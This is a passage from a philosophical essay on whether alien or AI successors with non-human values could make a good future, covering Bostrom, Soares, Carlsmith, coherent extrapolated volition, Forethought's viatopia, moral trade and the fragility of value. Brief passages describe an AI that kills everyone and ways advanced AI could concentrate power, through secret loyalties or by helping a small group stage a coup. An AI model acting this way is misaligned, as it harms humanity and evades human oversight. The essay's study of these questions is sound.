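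We would have a prudential reason to respect such norms if powerful beings treated us according to how we behaved. Bostrom thinks we could have moral reasons too. Morality might partly consist of these norms, or the host might understand morality better than we do, as it does nearly everything else. He also compares us to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment on a train. If all the other passengers have asked for the window to stay open, she has a reason to leave it open, even if she is strong enough to shut it.

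He would like any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and keeps some resources for its own purposes. It should not insist on whichever way of sharing influence looks fairest to us. Suppose, for example, that one civilisation has ten billion people and another is a single mind that uses a thousand times as much energy. Giving each individual one vote would let the people decide almost everything, whereas allocating votes by energy use would give the single mind 99.9% of them.

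Human values might suit the host because they are fairly easy to satisfy. Bostrom says we would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Both options offer one galaxy on average, so an agent that valued every additional galaxy equally would be indifferent between them. Such an agent has more reason than we do to fight for the last galaxy. The host might therefore want us to align our AI with human values to leave more for others.

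But he also describes a host that would want us to fail at alignment. If failed attempts nearly always produced AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consisted of such AIs, they might welcome another. This is a serious problem for deferring to the host, since their goal could be making paperclips. Even if we have reason to make modest sacrifices for the host, it doesn't follow that we should let it destroy what matters most to us.

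A critic writing on LessWrong in 2026 points out that the argument assumes the civilisations are rational in some sense, coordinate across enormous distances, and hold stable preferences about places they don't control. It also assumes that those preferences give us reasons to act and that a superintelligence can find out what they are. Advanced civilisations might instead hide from one another, lose interest in the outside world, or lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe let them do more computing with the same energy. And if one civilisation could impose a rule on the rest with almost no effort, the critic would call that domination rather than a norm.

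The critic also suggests some norms that don't depend on what a mind is made of. A mind should keep its beliefs accurate, give some weight to every being whose welfare matters, and make extreme suffering its first concern. It should also avoid irreversible steps and cooperate with its peers to the extent that their choices are linked. These norms are meant for reflective, cooperative agents. A paperclip maximiser with no rivals would have little reason to adopt them all.

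Minds could follow all of these norms and still create a dull universe. For example, machines without feelings might keep careful records, harm nobody and preserve their options until the last star went out. The critic uses the term "Fun Remainder" for what such a universe would lack, and asks whether it is only a leftover from human evolution.

Drawing on the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, the critic describes a capacity to pursue aims without knowing in advance exactly what would count as success, and to revise them along the way. Artists do this, but a mind with no interest in art, beauty or love might do it too. If minds need this capacity to choose their own goals, valuing it is not just a human taste. But a mind could have it without being kind, and the critic leaves open whether we would have a moral reason to defer to such a mind.

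The critic also ran early tests on language models, using thirty moral scenarios and written principles that gave the cosmic host either a 10% or a 90% chance of existing. GPT-5.1's answers generally favoured reducing suffering and Claude Opus 4.5's favoured human welfare, while Gemini 3 Pro was the most easily steered towards the host. These differences may only reflect how each company trained its model. Still, all three models learned largely from human writing, so their disagreement gives little reason to expect minds from different planets to settle on the same norms.

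### Why care for aliens may not come free

Like Yudkowsky, Nate Soares would welcome a future full of strange minds having kinds of fun he would struggle to understand. He thinks the best possible future would probably be unrecognisable to us, and hopes people will befriend new kinds of mind and even become them. He fears that AI systems built with present methods would leave nobody having any fun.

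He illustrates this with a story about humans who meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones cheerfully explain that they would like to kill the humans and take their resources, but the humans are too powerful. When the humans ask whether all sentient beings don't naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is just a human trait.

Soares distinguishes his taste for vanilla ice cream from his wish that everyone have ice cream they enjoy and that alien minds find satisfaction in their own ways. He needs AI systems to share the broader wish but not the taste for vanilla, and a mind that lacks the wish won't find it more compelling just because it is broad. So people who want AI systems to care about strange minds will have to work out how to make them care.

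Complexity alone would not make an AI's values worthwhile either. In another of his stories, an AI kills everyone and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but the AI feels nothing and there is no audience.

In an essay expanded with Rob Bensinger, Soares ranks several possible rulers of the future. He puts humans with a friendly superintelligence far above humans who never develop one. He thinks a random alien species might do much worse than either, but still far better than the AI we are likely to build. He calls the probabilities behind this ranking rough and unstable.

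Soares's argument shows that we can't infer an AI's kindness from our own, but not that AI systems will be unkind, and he says he is mainly stating his position. A system trained on human writing might pick up some concern for others, and how much would depend on the training. Hanson could also point to the drones' willingness to trade as evidence that peace doesn't require affection, although they were willing only because the humans were strong.

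### The view that only experiences like ours count

Soares and Christiano assume that a very alien life could be worth living. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* questions this. It argues that if happiness is just a satisfied reward function, then a paperclip maximiser is happy whenever it makes paperclips. An electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" might also count as happy when set to "pleasure", and hardly anyone would want to fill a galaxy with such switches. The paper therefore starts from human experience as we know it, and values other beings' experiences only as far as they resemble it.

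In a more tentative part of the essay, the author defines consciousness as similarity to one's own mind. This implies that an American should regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than another American. The author acknowledges this implication and is very reluctant to accept it, but takes some comfort from how similar most humans are.

A commenter asks about aliens who follow the same rule and so place no value on human love or humour. The author replies that the aliens would disagree with our values without being objectively wrong. The commenter then asks whether the author would say the same if the aliens, having no comparable experience, saw nothing bad in torturing humans. Someone who denies that there are objective values can still oppose those aliens, but she can't say that they reason worse than she does.

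The switch is a good reason not to treat every reward as a pleasure, but it doesn't show that experience gets its value from resemblance to humans. The commenter suggests using resemblance as evidence instead. We can be fairly confident that a rat enjoys something when its brain and behaviour resemble those of a happy human, but its enjoyment may matter because of how it feels to the rat. On this view, less resemblance should make us less sure about what a mind feels, without making the mind matter less.

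### Welfare, respect and control

The argument so far has not separated the questions of whether a mind's life has value, whether its goals deserve respect, and whether it should inherit control of the future. Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser) helps separate them by distinguishing caring about an agent's preferences from caring about its welfare. His main example concerns preferences and involves a group of humans who like paperclips.

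If kind, law-abiding people spend their own money on paperclips and stack them in their garages and back gardens, a liberal society has no more reason to stop them than to stop people who collect stamps. Carlsmith thinks we should treat peaceful AI systems with similar goals in much the same way. He thinks we shouldn't kill or enslave them, and should help them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so. He objects, for instance, to teaching aliens the value of friendship, which Soares seems to favour. But his tolerance doesn't extend to sadists who want torture chambers in their gardens.

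He is even inclined to respect the goals of some agents that aren't conscious, though he doesn't defend this at length. Our idea of consciousness may turn out to be confused. Aliens with a slightly different idea of it might examine our brains, decide we lacked what they thought mattered, and conclude that they could do as they liked with us.

Carlsmith then imagines that the paperclip enthusiasts become the most powerful group on Earth. They do it honestly, by working harder and cooperating better than everyone else, and they make everyone richer in the process. They will always respect other people's rights and leave them large estates, but they will turn most of the reachable galaxies into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but still very different from murder or conquest, because nobody owns the distant galaxies. He also thinks it would not justify the same violence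 in response.

Respecting someone's goals doesn't require giving them the universe. But Carlsmith also thinks it would be wrong to deny AI systems all influence. If AIs whose welfare matters already live among us when people decide how to share power, excluding them for not being human would be prejudice, and the argument that they have different values would justify excluding many humans too.

Some simple cases show that the three judgements can differ. The answers below mostly follow Carlsmith, but the unconscious caretaker is an added case.

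| Kind of mind | Does its life have value? | Do its goals deserve respect? | Should it inherit control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist who enjoys life | Yes, on most views | Not the goal of hurting others | No |
| Peaceful makers of paperclips, if conscious | Yes, if their lives go well | Yes, within their own property | Not of nearly everything |
| An unconscious caretaker that looks after others well | Perhaps not | Perhaps | Possibly |

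The strange minds' lives very probably have value, though someone who counts only experiences like ours would disagree. Their goals deserve respect as long as pursuing them doesn't harm anyone. It is harder to say whether they should inherit control, because their daily lives don't reveal how they would treat outsiders. Two populations could look identical to a visitor who saw them only at work, yet one might protect any other creatures it found while the other might use them as building material.

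### Choosing among non-human minds

People who want non-human minds to set their own values still need a reason to prefer some of those minds to others. If all values were equally good, a universe of paperclips would be as good as one full of strange minds. One of Christiano's commenters nearly accepts this. If humanity went extinct, he would be glad it had at least left a permanent mark on the universe, and he expects our distant biological descendants to have values almost as ridiculous to him as a paperclip maximiser's. But he would still prefer a universe of varied, conscious beings.

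Another commenter says that an unaligned AI is valuable only if it is in fact aligned, and that people would hand the universe to Christiano's simulated creatures only because they hoped the creatures' values were close enough to their own. This is partly a dispute about words, since Christiano calls an AI aligned only if it is trying to do what its operators want. An AI without that aim could still create a future its operators would admire. But the commenter is right that the operators would be relying on their own values when they judged it a good successor.

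A third commenter proposes a test for this. You ask whether you could imagine wanting what the AI wants if only inessential facts about you were different. A woman who loves music could easily imagine loving some alien pastime instead. She might find it much harder to imagine not caring whether anyone suffered, and decide that caring about suffering was essential to her. The test removes most values that are particular to humans. But she has to decide which facts are essential, and another person, or an ant queen, could decide differently.

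The same difficulty arises if we favour minds because they are conscious, cooperate, or can revise their goals, since somebody could ask why each of those qualities matters. A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* wonders whether even taking the interests of all sentient beings into account is too human a value. The cosmic host could provide a non-human standpoint if its norms really were part of morality, but nobody knows what those norms are, so for now a person who defers to the host is acting on her own belief in humility.

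None of this makes it a mistake to welcome alien values. The woman who was glad that an alien was thriving among the rocks was also judging from a human standpoint, and that did the alien no harm. The human standpoint matters more when people build a mind than when they meet one. People can leave an alien civilisation to follow the values it already has, but an engineer has to give a new mind its first values, or at least choose the process that produces them. That is why the engineer who built Dot couldn't claim to be deferring to her wish for a lit lamp.

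### Successors in the four test futures

The free society treats its non-biological members well, but Carlsmith's argument suggests that they should also have a say in how it is run. Hanson would expect the society's values to keep changing and would not consider that a disaster. If its hundred billion people were content with a modest part of the universe and left the rest to others, they might also be good cosmic citizens.

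The bliss minds' pleasure may have value, but they have no projects to respect and could not run anything. Whoever maintains them would control their future, so a theorist would want to know the caretaker's values. The author who counts only experiences like ours would doubt that their pleasure matters much, since a mind that feels only pleasure may have little in common with us.

The contented minds are satisfied with their small rooms, and anyone who respects their goals should leave them there. That isn't a reason to create them, because a future full of such minds would reflect what their makers wanted. They would be harmless rulers, but they would do nothing with a galaxy under their control.

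The strange minds are the best case for letting others set their own values. Soares would be delighted by a universe of such beings, and Christiano might well count them as good successors if they were willing to cooperate. But it would be sensible to find out how they would treat anyone already living in a galaxy before giving them control of it.

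## Leaving the choice to future reflection

People planning a whole future can pick a theory of value and build what it recommends, or they can choose a process that will produce the future's values. Earlier attempts at the first approach are discouraging. In Forethought's essay *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that since Plato's *Republic* writers have described scores of ideal societies that now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to think the same of our own visions of an ideal society. Some writers therefore want people today to settle only how to choose, and to leave the choice itself to people who know more.

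### Extrapolating what people want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

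Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should help humanity in the same way. It would model each person in enough detail to predict what that person would want after certain improvements. Fred would know more, think faster, and be more the person he wishes he were. For example, if he plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the AI would leave the killing out of his volition. Fred would also have grown up further with other people, because Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what each of us would decide in isolation. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists slightly different conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at its speed, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

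Everyone alive would count, and the programmers would have no more say than anyone else. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough, which is why the volition is called coherent. Yudkowsky meant the strength and clarity of a preference to matter as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak, confused preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Where predictions of what people would want varied widely, the AI would keep options open and wait for people to decide.

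Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. By the time he published, he worried that such rules would make a flawed starting design too hard to replace, and he was inclined to let people's extrapolated selves decide whether to adopt them.

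*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents its proposal as an alternative to programming any particular normative theory into a machine. The initial AI would ask what humanity wanted in its place, which might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. Before anyone irrevocably started the process, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

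One of Yudkowsky's correspondents worried that 80% of humanity might vote to deprive the other 20% of any say. Yudkowsky accepted that his design allowed this. He could have added a list of rights, but the list would have been his own, and he expected to get at least three in ten wrong.

### Pausing to think, or learning to steer

The long reflection, an idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted, relies on living people rather than predictions about them. Humanity would first reach a stable condition, safe from calamity. People would then debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be, improving their views through argument. The largest and least reversible decisions would presumably wait for the results. This requires restraint from everyone, because if one country began filling distant galaxies with the kind of mind it preferred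 after ten years, it would settle part of the question before the others had finished debating it.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life. Forethought also adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever their other goals, to describe what a society would need. For a society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. A viatopia might also keep many futures possible, encourage people to examine their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. It would have to be stable enough that nobody could easily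 overturn these arrangements.

In a viatopia, the members' views are the ones that count, though the essay does not specify how they would vote or bargain. They could act on one question as soon as they had settled it and continue debating the rest, as long as they kept enough alternatives open.

### Whether a procedure can avoid fixing tastes

These proposals have much less human content than fun theory, since none of them lists human pleasures. Yudkowsky argues for this restraint by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask what they could tell an atheist programmer so that even he would not ruin it. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and would want them to follow too, such as distrusting his present self, working out what he would think if he knew more, and including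 everyone in the calculation. Yudkowsky would give the al-Qaeda programmers the same advice, so he follows it himself.

People with opposed values might well accept such a procedure before they know its results. But somebody still has to design it, and the design favors some interests and values over others. It counts all living humans, but it counts chimpanzees and AI systems only if the extrapolated humans decide to include them. The designer also has to decide how far to extrapolate, and the terrorists in Yudkowsky's example would want to go far enough for everyone to accept Islam. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The approach therefore still depends on a human standpoint, which now shapes the procedure rather than a list of goods.

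### One person, many ideal selves

Ideal-advisor theories define what is good for a person as what an improved version of her would want for her. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether anyone could be such an advisor. To compare possible lives fairly, the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside, but living one life can spoil her ability to appreciate another. Someone who has seen what the wider world offers can't know firsthand what it is like to be Amish and never to have known the alternatives. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would eventually have to remember them all and weigh them with some particular temperament. Rosati also doubted that a person changed that much would have any special authority over the original.

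Carlsmith illustrates the last worry by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to build vast arrays of tiny mirrored machines, which are something like happiness but probably not conscious, and it can't explain their appeal to him. He would prefer a world of happy puppies. He would agree with the giant brain if he became it, but his agreement wouldn't show whether it had grown wiser or gone astray.

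More facts can correct mistakes about means, such as Fred's guess about the boxes. They don't settle how a person should balance her intuitions against simple principles, or whether she should read a novel that contains no errors but turns its readers into egoists. The order in which she learns things can matter too. Suppose Nora divides 100 points between pleasure and achievement by how much she thinks each matters, starting with 50 for each. She plans to spend one year in bliss and another on demanding work. A year of either one moves her halfway towards caring about nothing else if she already gives that good at least 50 points. If she gives it fewer, she distrusts the experience and moves only a tenth of the way.

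| Order of experiences | Points for pleasure after one year | After two years | After repeating both years in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss, then work | 75 | 67.5 | About 75 |
| Work, then bliss | 25 | 32.5 | About 25 |

After two years, both versions of Nora have had the same two experiences and could know all the same facts. One would fill a galaxy with bliss minds, and the other might prefer minds that work for centuries on ambitious projects. Further experience makes their views diverge. Averaging their answers would give pleasure 50 points, the same number she began with.

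Nora could say now which order she trusts, but she may be as undecided about that as about pleasure and achievement. Her later selves can't settle it either, since each could endorse the order that produced her. Carlsmith finds the same problem in choosing any method of idealising people. If a theorist chooses the method using the person's present attitudes, those attitudes escape the scrutiny that her other attitudes receive. The theorist can't use her ideal attitudes instead without already having chosen a method for finding out what they are.

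Defenders can reply that a person's ideal selves may still agree on a good deal despite their many disagreements. Carlsmith accepts that hardly any of his possible selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so those choices would be mistakes for him. Extrapolated volition is meant to act only on such agreement. If small accidents made someone's later wishes unpredictable, as Roko feared, Yudkowsky would have the AI give those wishes less weight. This is a good defence of the procedure's safety, but it also means that the procedure might never determine what to do with a galaxy.

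Another defence of leaving the choice to reflection is a wager. If every reasonable way of reflecting leads to the same conclusion, a person who ignores that conclusion loses a great deal. If different ways lead to different conclusions, none of them is uniquely correct, so she loses nothing by following one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that she can lose something she cares about. The wager suits Nora, who is undecided, better than someone who has devoted her life to ending suffering and might be indifferent to it after reflecting.

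Carlsmith would treat ideal selves as advisers whom a person may overrule. He thinks she must at some point create her values by choosing, because no hypothetical self can do it for her. That seems right for one person, but a civilisation would still need some way to proceed when its members chose differently from one another.

### Why reflection may not bring agreement

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to understand what is best and want to pursue it. They assume a fussy view, on which few futures are nearly as good as the best one, so rough agreement would not be enough.

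They doubt that today's agreement is much evidence that people would still agree after more reflection. Most of it concerns goods that are useful on almost any view, and people also gain by conforming. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People also haven't reflected for long, so their views may not have had time to diverge. Two walkers who start at the same spot and each go ten metres can't end up more than twenty metres apart, but after a hundred miles each they could be two hundred miles apart.

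Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance that future reflection will choose well. We judge the past by modern values, so we should expect history to seem to have moved in the right direction. Even if the progress is real, much of it came from groups who protested on their own behalf. Animals such as chickens can't do that, and neither could a digital servant designed never to complain.

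AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, which may account for much of present disagreement. But people might choose advisers the way politicians do, to help them pursue aims they already have. Forethought gives the example of someone buying her partner a birthday present. She may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection she would spend the money on strangers, and still see no reason to defer to that later self.

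People might become more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they would earn $800 billion a year, yet they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of those earnings. Future technology would also give people new ways to spend on themselves, such as buying thousands of extra years of life or thousands of happy copies of themselves.

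Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that agreement is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people might eventually discover them, but the truths could be so alien that few would want to act on them. If there are none, nothing draws people who start with different moral views towards the same answer. Carlsmith pointed out that even two hedonists could disagree about which pleasure is best. They would be choosing from an immense range of experiences, including kinds nobody has ever had. Both halves of the argument are plausible, though the first relies on a guess about what moral truths would be like.

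### Trade between value systems

People who never agree may still be able to help each other. In a moral trade, each side gives up something it cares less about so that the world gets better by both sides' values. Suppose Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter. Bob can start recycling if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might keep the Milky Way for a society like the free society, while total utilitarians take the other galaxies. Each group could consider the result nearly as good as having everything.

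Sometimes the two sides can share resources instead of dividing them. Suppose a hedonist wants blissful minds and her neighbour wants wise ones. If they split a galaxy, each gets half of what she wants, but if they fill it with minds that are both blissful and wise, each might get 90%. Trade could also protect a minority's concerns. If most people cared little about digital minds but could treat them well while giving up little, the few who cared greatly could offer something in return for better treatment. Forethought thinks such bargaining offers the most realistic route to a near-best future, and considers cases where as few as one person in a million holds the correct view.

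Similar values don't always make trade easier. Two believers who each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The same could be true of two hedonists with different ideas of perfect pleasure, if each valued every extra galaxy as much as the last.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat them unless Bob gave her his resources. Whether or not he gave in, he would wish she had never been there. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to people who are more willing.

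The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if negotiations fail. Thomas Cederborg noticed a problem with a bargaining method that would, in that case, give total power to a person chosen by lottery. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and the other 99% would create a heaven for all. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the majority's expected result from the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% every galaxy in exchange for a promise not to build hell.

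Concentrated power could prevent useful trades. The fewer people who hold power, the less likely any of them is to have the right values, and outsiders would have little to bargain with. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes three ways advanced AI could concentrate power. AI systems might be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions, they might have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group might gain sole access to AI capable of supporting a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill adds a less dramatic route, in which society hands more decisions to AI systems and a few companies, or a few people inside them, determine how those systems use their discretion. Spreading power widely would not be enough, because a majority could still ban something a minority valued above everything else.

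Even someone who doubts that agreement is possible can sensibly act as though it were, instead of seizing as much power as she can. Forethought supports this with a rough comparison based on guessed figures. If hardly anyone's values converge, a person who multiplied her tiny share of power by a hundred might gain about a millionth of what total control would be worth to her. If values converge widely, a surviving civilisation might achieve a tenth of the best possible future, and she could do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000.

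### What counts as damage in the meantime

People still have to act while they reflect, and they need a provisional theory of value to tell which of their actions do damage. They can't keep every option open, because settling a galaxy ends the chance to leave it wild, and waiting wastes the energy its stars give off. Even avoiding catastrophe depends on what counts as one. According to Forethought, factory farms now kill over 70 billion land animals a year. At that rate, over 70 trillion would die during a thousand years of reflection. Someone who gives moral weight to chickens would want to close the farms first, though someone who values only humans might accept the delay.

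People would also have to decide which changes to a mind are part of reflection and which damage it. Nora's year of bliss might be education or brainwashing, and allowing or banning it would affect the result of the reflection. Yudkowsky considers the same problem in infants. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated it in isolation might produce something quite different. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a terrible mistake, though he allows that later people might disagree.

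Unlike a full theory of value, a provisional one can leave open whether music is better than mathematics and how large the best minds are. It could forbid torture, deception and conquest, favour reversible steps, and require a stronger case for creating something new on a vast scale than for protecting what exists. Most of the theories considered so far would support following these rules for a while, but they would differ on how much is lost by waiting. MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and nobody can answer without giving some weight to the people who would die in the meantime.

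### Postponing a verdict on the four test futures

The free society comes closest to a viatopia, since it is safe, peaceful and tolerant, and its science is still advancing. A defender of reflection would ask whether its people ever question their values, since they are so happy that they may see no reason to. She would object if they committed every galaxy to their own way of life, because they would then be treating a society that is good for reflection as the final goal.

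The bliss minds can't reflect, so turning everyone into them would end the inquiry. That is a strong reason not to do it now, but not a reason to think that their future is bad. People who had reflected for a million years might decide that the hedonists were right.

The contented minds can give an opinion, but their makers chose it for them. If each had a vote, anyone could win by manufacturing enough voters. A procedure needs rules about whose views count before it can produce an answer, and those rules can't be based on the contented minds' approval.

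The strange minds might be what humans would become after reflecting well or badly. A visitor could learn more from their history than from their present lives. She could ask whether their ancestors understood each change, whether anyone forced them to accept it, and whether they could have turned back. With good answers, she would have some reason to trust the result. She still wouldn't know whether a galaxy of strange minds is better than a galaxy of free societies, since equally careful histories might have led to either.

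## How much is lost if the theory is slightly wrong

People who reflect for a long time before choosing a theory of value may still choose one that is slightly wrong. They might require the future to satisfy a human taste that doesn't matter, or leave out something that does. The dispute over tastes is minor if such a mistake would reduce the future's value by a few percent, but among the most important if it would eliminate nearly all of that value.

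Some small errors in a theory of value would lose a lot of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill count impatience as one of these errors. Suppose people in the year 2100 give each year 2% less weight than the year before. They can make 2100 better by one unit, but this would make every year half a unit worse for a million years, starting in 2400. After discounting, they count the later losses as about 0.06 units, so they go ahead. Someone who weighed all years equally would count a loss of about half a million units.

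*No Easy Eutopia* examines how common such losses are. It asks how many of the futures humanity might reach come close to the best one, assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries much harder than people do now to bring about the best outcome.

### Measuring a future by a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by comparing gambles. They give the best feasible future a value of 1 and extinction, with no worthwhile successor, a value of 0. To value any other future, they find the gamble between these two outcomes that would be exactly as good as having that future for certain. If that gamble has a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, the future is worth 0.3.

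The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future, and a eutopia has at least 90%. On a fussy view, fewer than about 1% of futures would be mostly great unless people deliberately aimed for the best.

Defined this way, fussiness is a surprising claim. Suppose humanity could have either the free society for certain, or a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) grant that intuition strongly favours the free society. If that intuition is right, the free society is worth more than 0.1. They conclude that it is mistaken, but they are only ranking outcomes, so someone could agree that the gamble is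 better and still think it wrong to impose it on other people.

The size of the loss affects what people should work on. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of what it could. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, 36 times as much. He thinks improving surviving futures is probably harder than guaranteeing survival, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

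### Five factors multiplied together

A future could go well in most respects and still lose nearly all its value if each good thing is worth little without the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would make the future thirty times as valuable.

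If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 2^−5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, so the first has only about 7% of the value of the second.

The essay treats the future worth 0.48 as the best feasible one here, but elsewhere it defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile. In the model, a future at that higher percentile is worth about 0.64, which lowers the 7% to about 5%. The change also matters for the 1% test of fussiness, because about 1.6% of futures are mostly great by the lower standard and about 0.6% are by the higher one.

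The result depends much more on multiplying independent factors than on which percentile counts as the best. The next table keeps the same five factors but combines them in other ways.

| How the factors combine | Average future | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 75th as a share of 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 7% |
| Multiplied, all five always equal | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 24% |
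| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 68% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by comparing futures with lives. Someone with good friends, good health and plenty of money may have severe depression, and her wellbeing may then be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone who has everything. This shows that one serious problem can greatly reduce how good a life is. But her friendships do not become worthless, so the right way to combine the parts of a life is probably somewhere between multiplying and averaging.

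The factors may not be independent either. A society that reasons well about digital minds will probably reason well about population too. In a comment under the summary, Moorhouse points out that linking the factors more closely can greatly raise the future's expected value without improving any single factor on average. In the table, the average future is more than five times as good when the factors are perfectly linked.

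Carl Shulman, commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, accepts for the sake of argument that value is extremely fragile and asks what anyone could then do. With a hundred independent factors, the average future is worth less than one part in 10^30 of the best possible future, and perfecting one factor would only double that tiny value. Shulman concludes that people can do far more good in worlds that would otherwise get most things right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims. MacAskill agrees if there are a hundred factors but is less sure if there are five. People might also supply the one thing missing from a society that has everything else, or improve all the factors together.

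The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below zero. Allowing negative factors would not be enough to fix this, since two of them would multiply to give a positive value. And when lives are bad on the whole, making a civilisation larger makes things worse. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asks why the essays assume that the future will be good. Moorhouse answers that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he doesn't consider them very unlikely or unimportant. That is a reasonable choice for essays about improving good futures, but it means the model can't be used to judge whether a larger or more powerful civilisation would be an improvement.

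### Many lives or better ones

Population is one of the factors a civilisation could easily get wrong. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can meet all of several conditions that each seem obvious, so choosing any theory means accepting something that looks wrong.

With a fixed stock of resources, the total view may favour vast numbers of modestly good lives, while a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount from the value of each life, may favour fewer, better ones. A civilisation that followed the wrong view could miss almost all the available value.

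The length of lives also matters. Suppose a computer can run a happy mind for a thousand years, and each year is worth one unit of wellbeing. Its owners could run one mind the whole time, or run 365,000 minds for a day each, shutting each down when it finishes a task. If wellbeing simply adds up over time, both choices are worth 1,000 on the total view. On a critical-level view that subtracts 5 units per life, the single long life is worth 995 and the short lives together are worth 1,000 − 5 × 365,000, or about minus 1.8 million. The owners might never notice the moral question, since every mind would be happy for as long as it ran.

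The commenter OscarD suggests a variable-value view that multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. If that function levels off early enough, a civilisation could achieve most of its potential without filling the galaxies. MacAskill raises several problems in reply, including that the view would probably make near-term extinction look very attractive. He also notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed the simplest such view.

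Under OscarD's proposal, a future loses little value if it has the wrong number of people, but it can lose a lot if their lives are less good than they could be. If engineers could make minds a thousand times happier than people in the free society, a future of ordinary happy people could have at most a thousandth of the value of a future with the same number of engineered minds.

### Value that grows with resources

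The toy model assumes that value is fragile. In their other argument, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value changes as a civilisation gains resources. On a linear view, such as the total view, doubling the resources doubles that value, at least on very large scales. The value of what happens in one galaxy adds to the total regardless of what happens in the others.

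Linear views are fussy partly because of scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If an ideal society filled the Milky Way and nobody used the other galaxies for anything very good, it would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The free society, which may never leave the solar system, would achieve far less.

A civilisation could use every galaxy and still miss most of the achievable value, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. Wealth and scientific citations have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few very large cases account for much of the total, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the same of value per unit of resources. The best use might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it produces a thousand times as much value per joule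 as ordinary happy people do, a civilisation that filled every galaxy with such people would reach 0.1% of the best feasible value.

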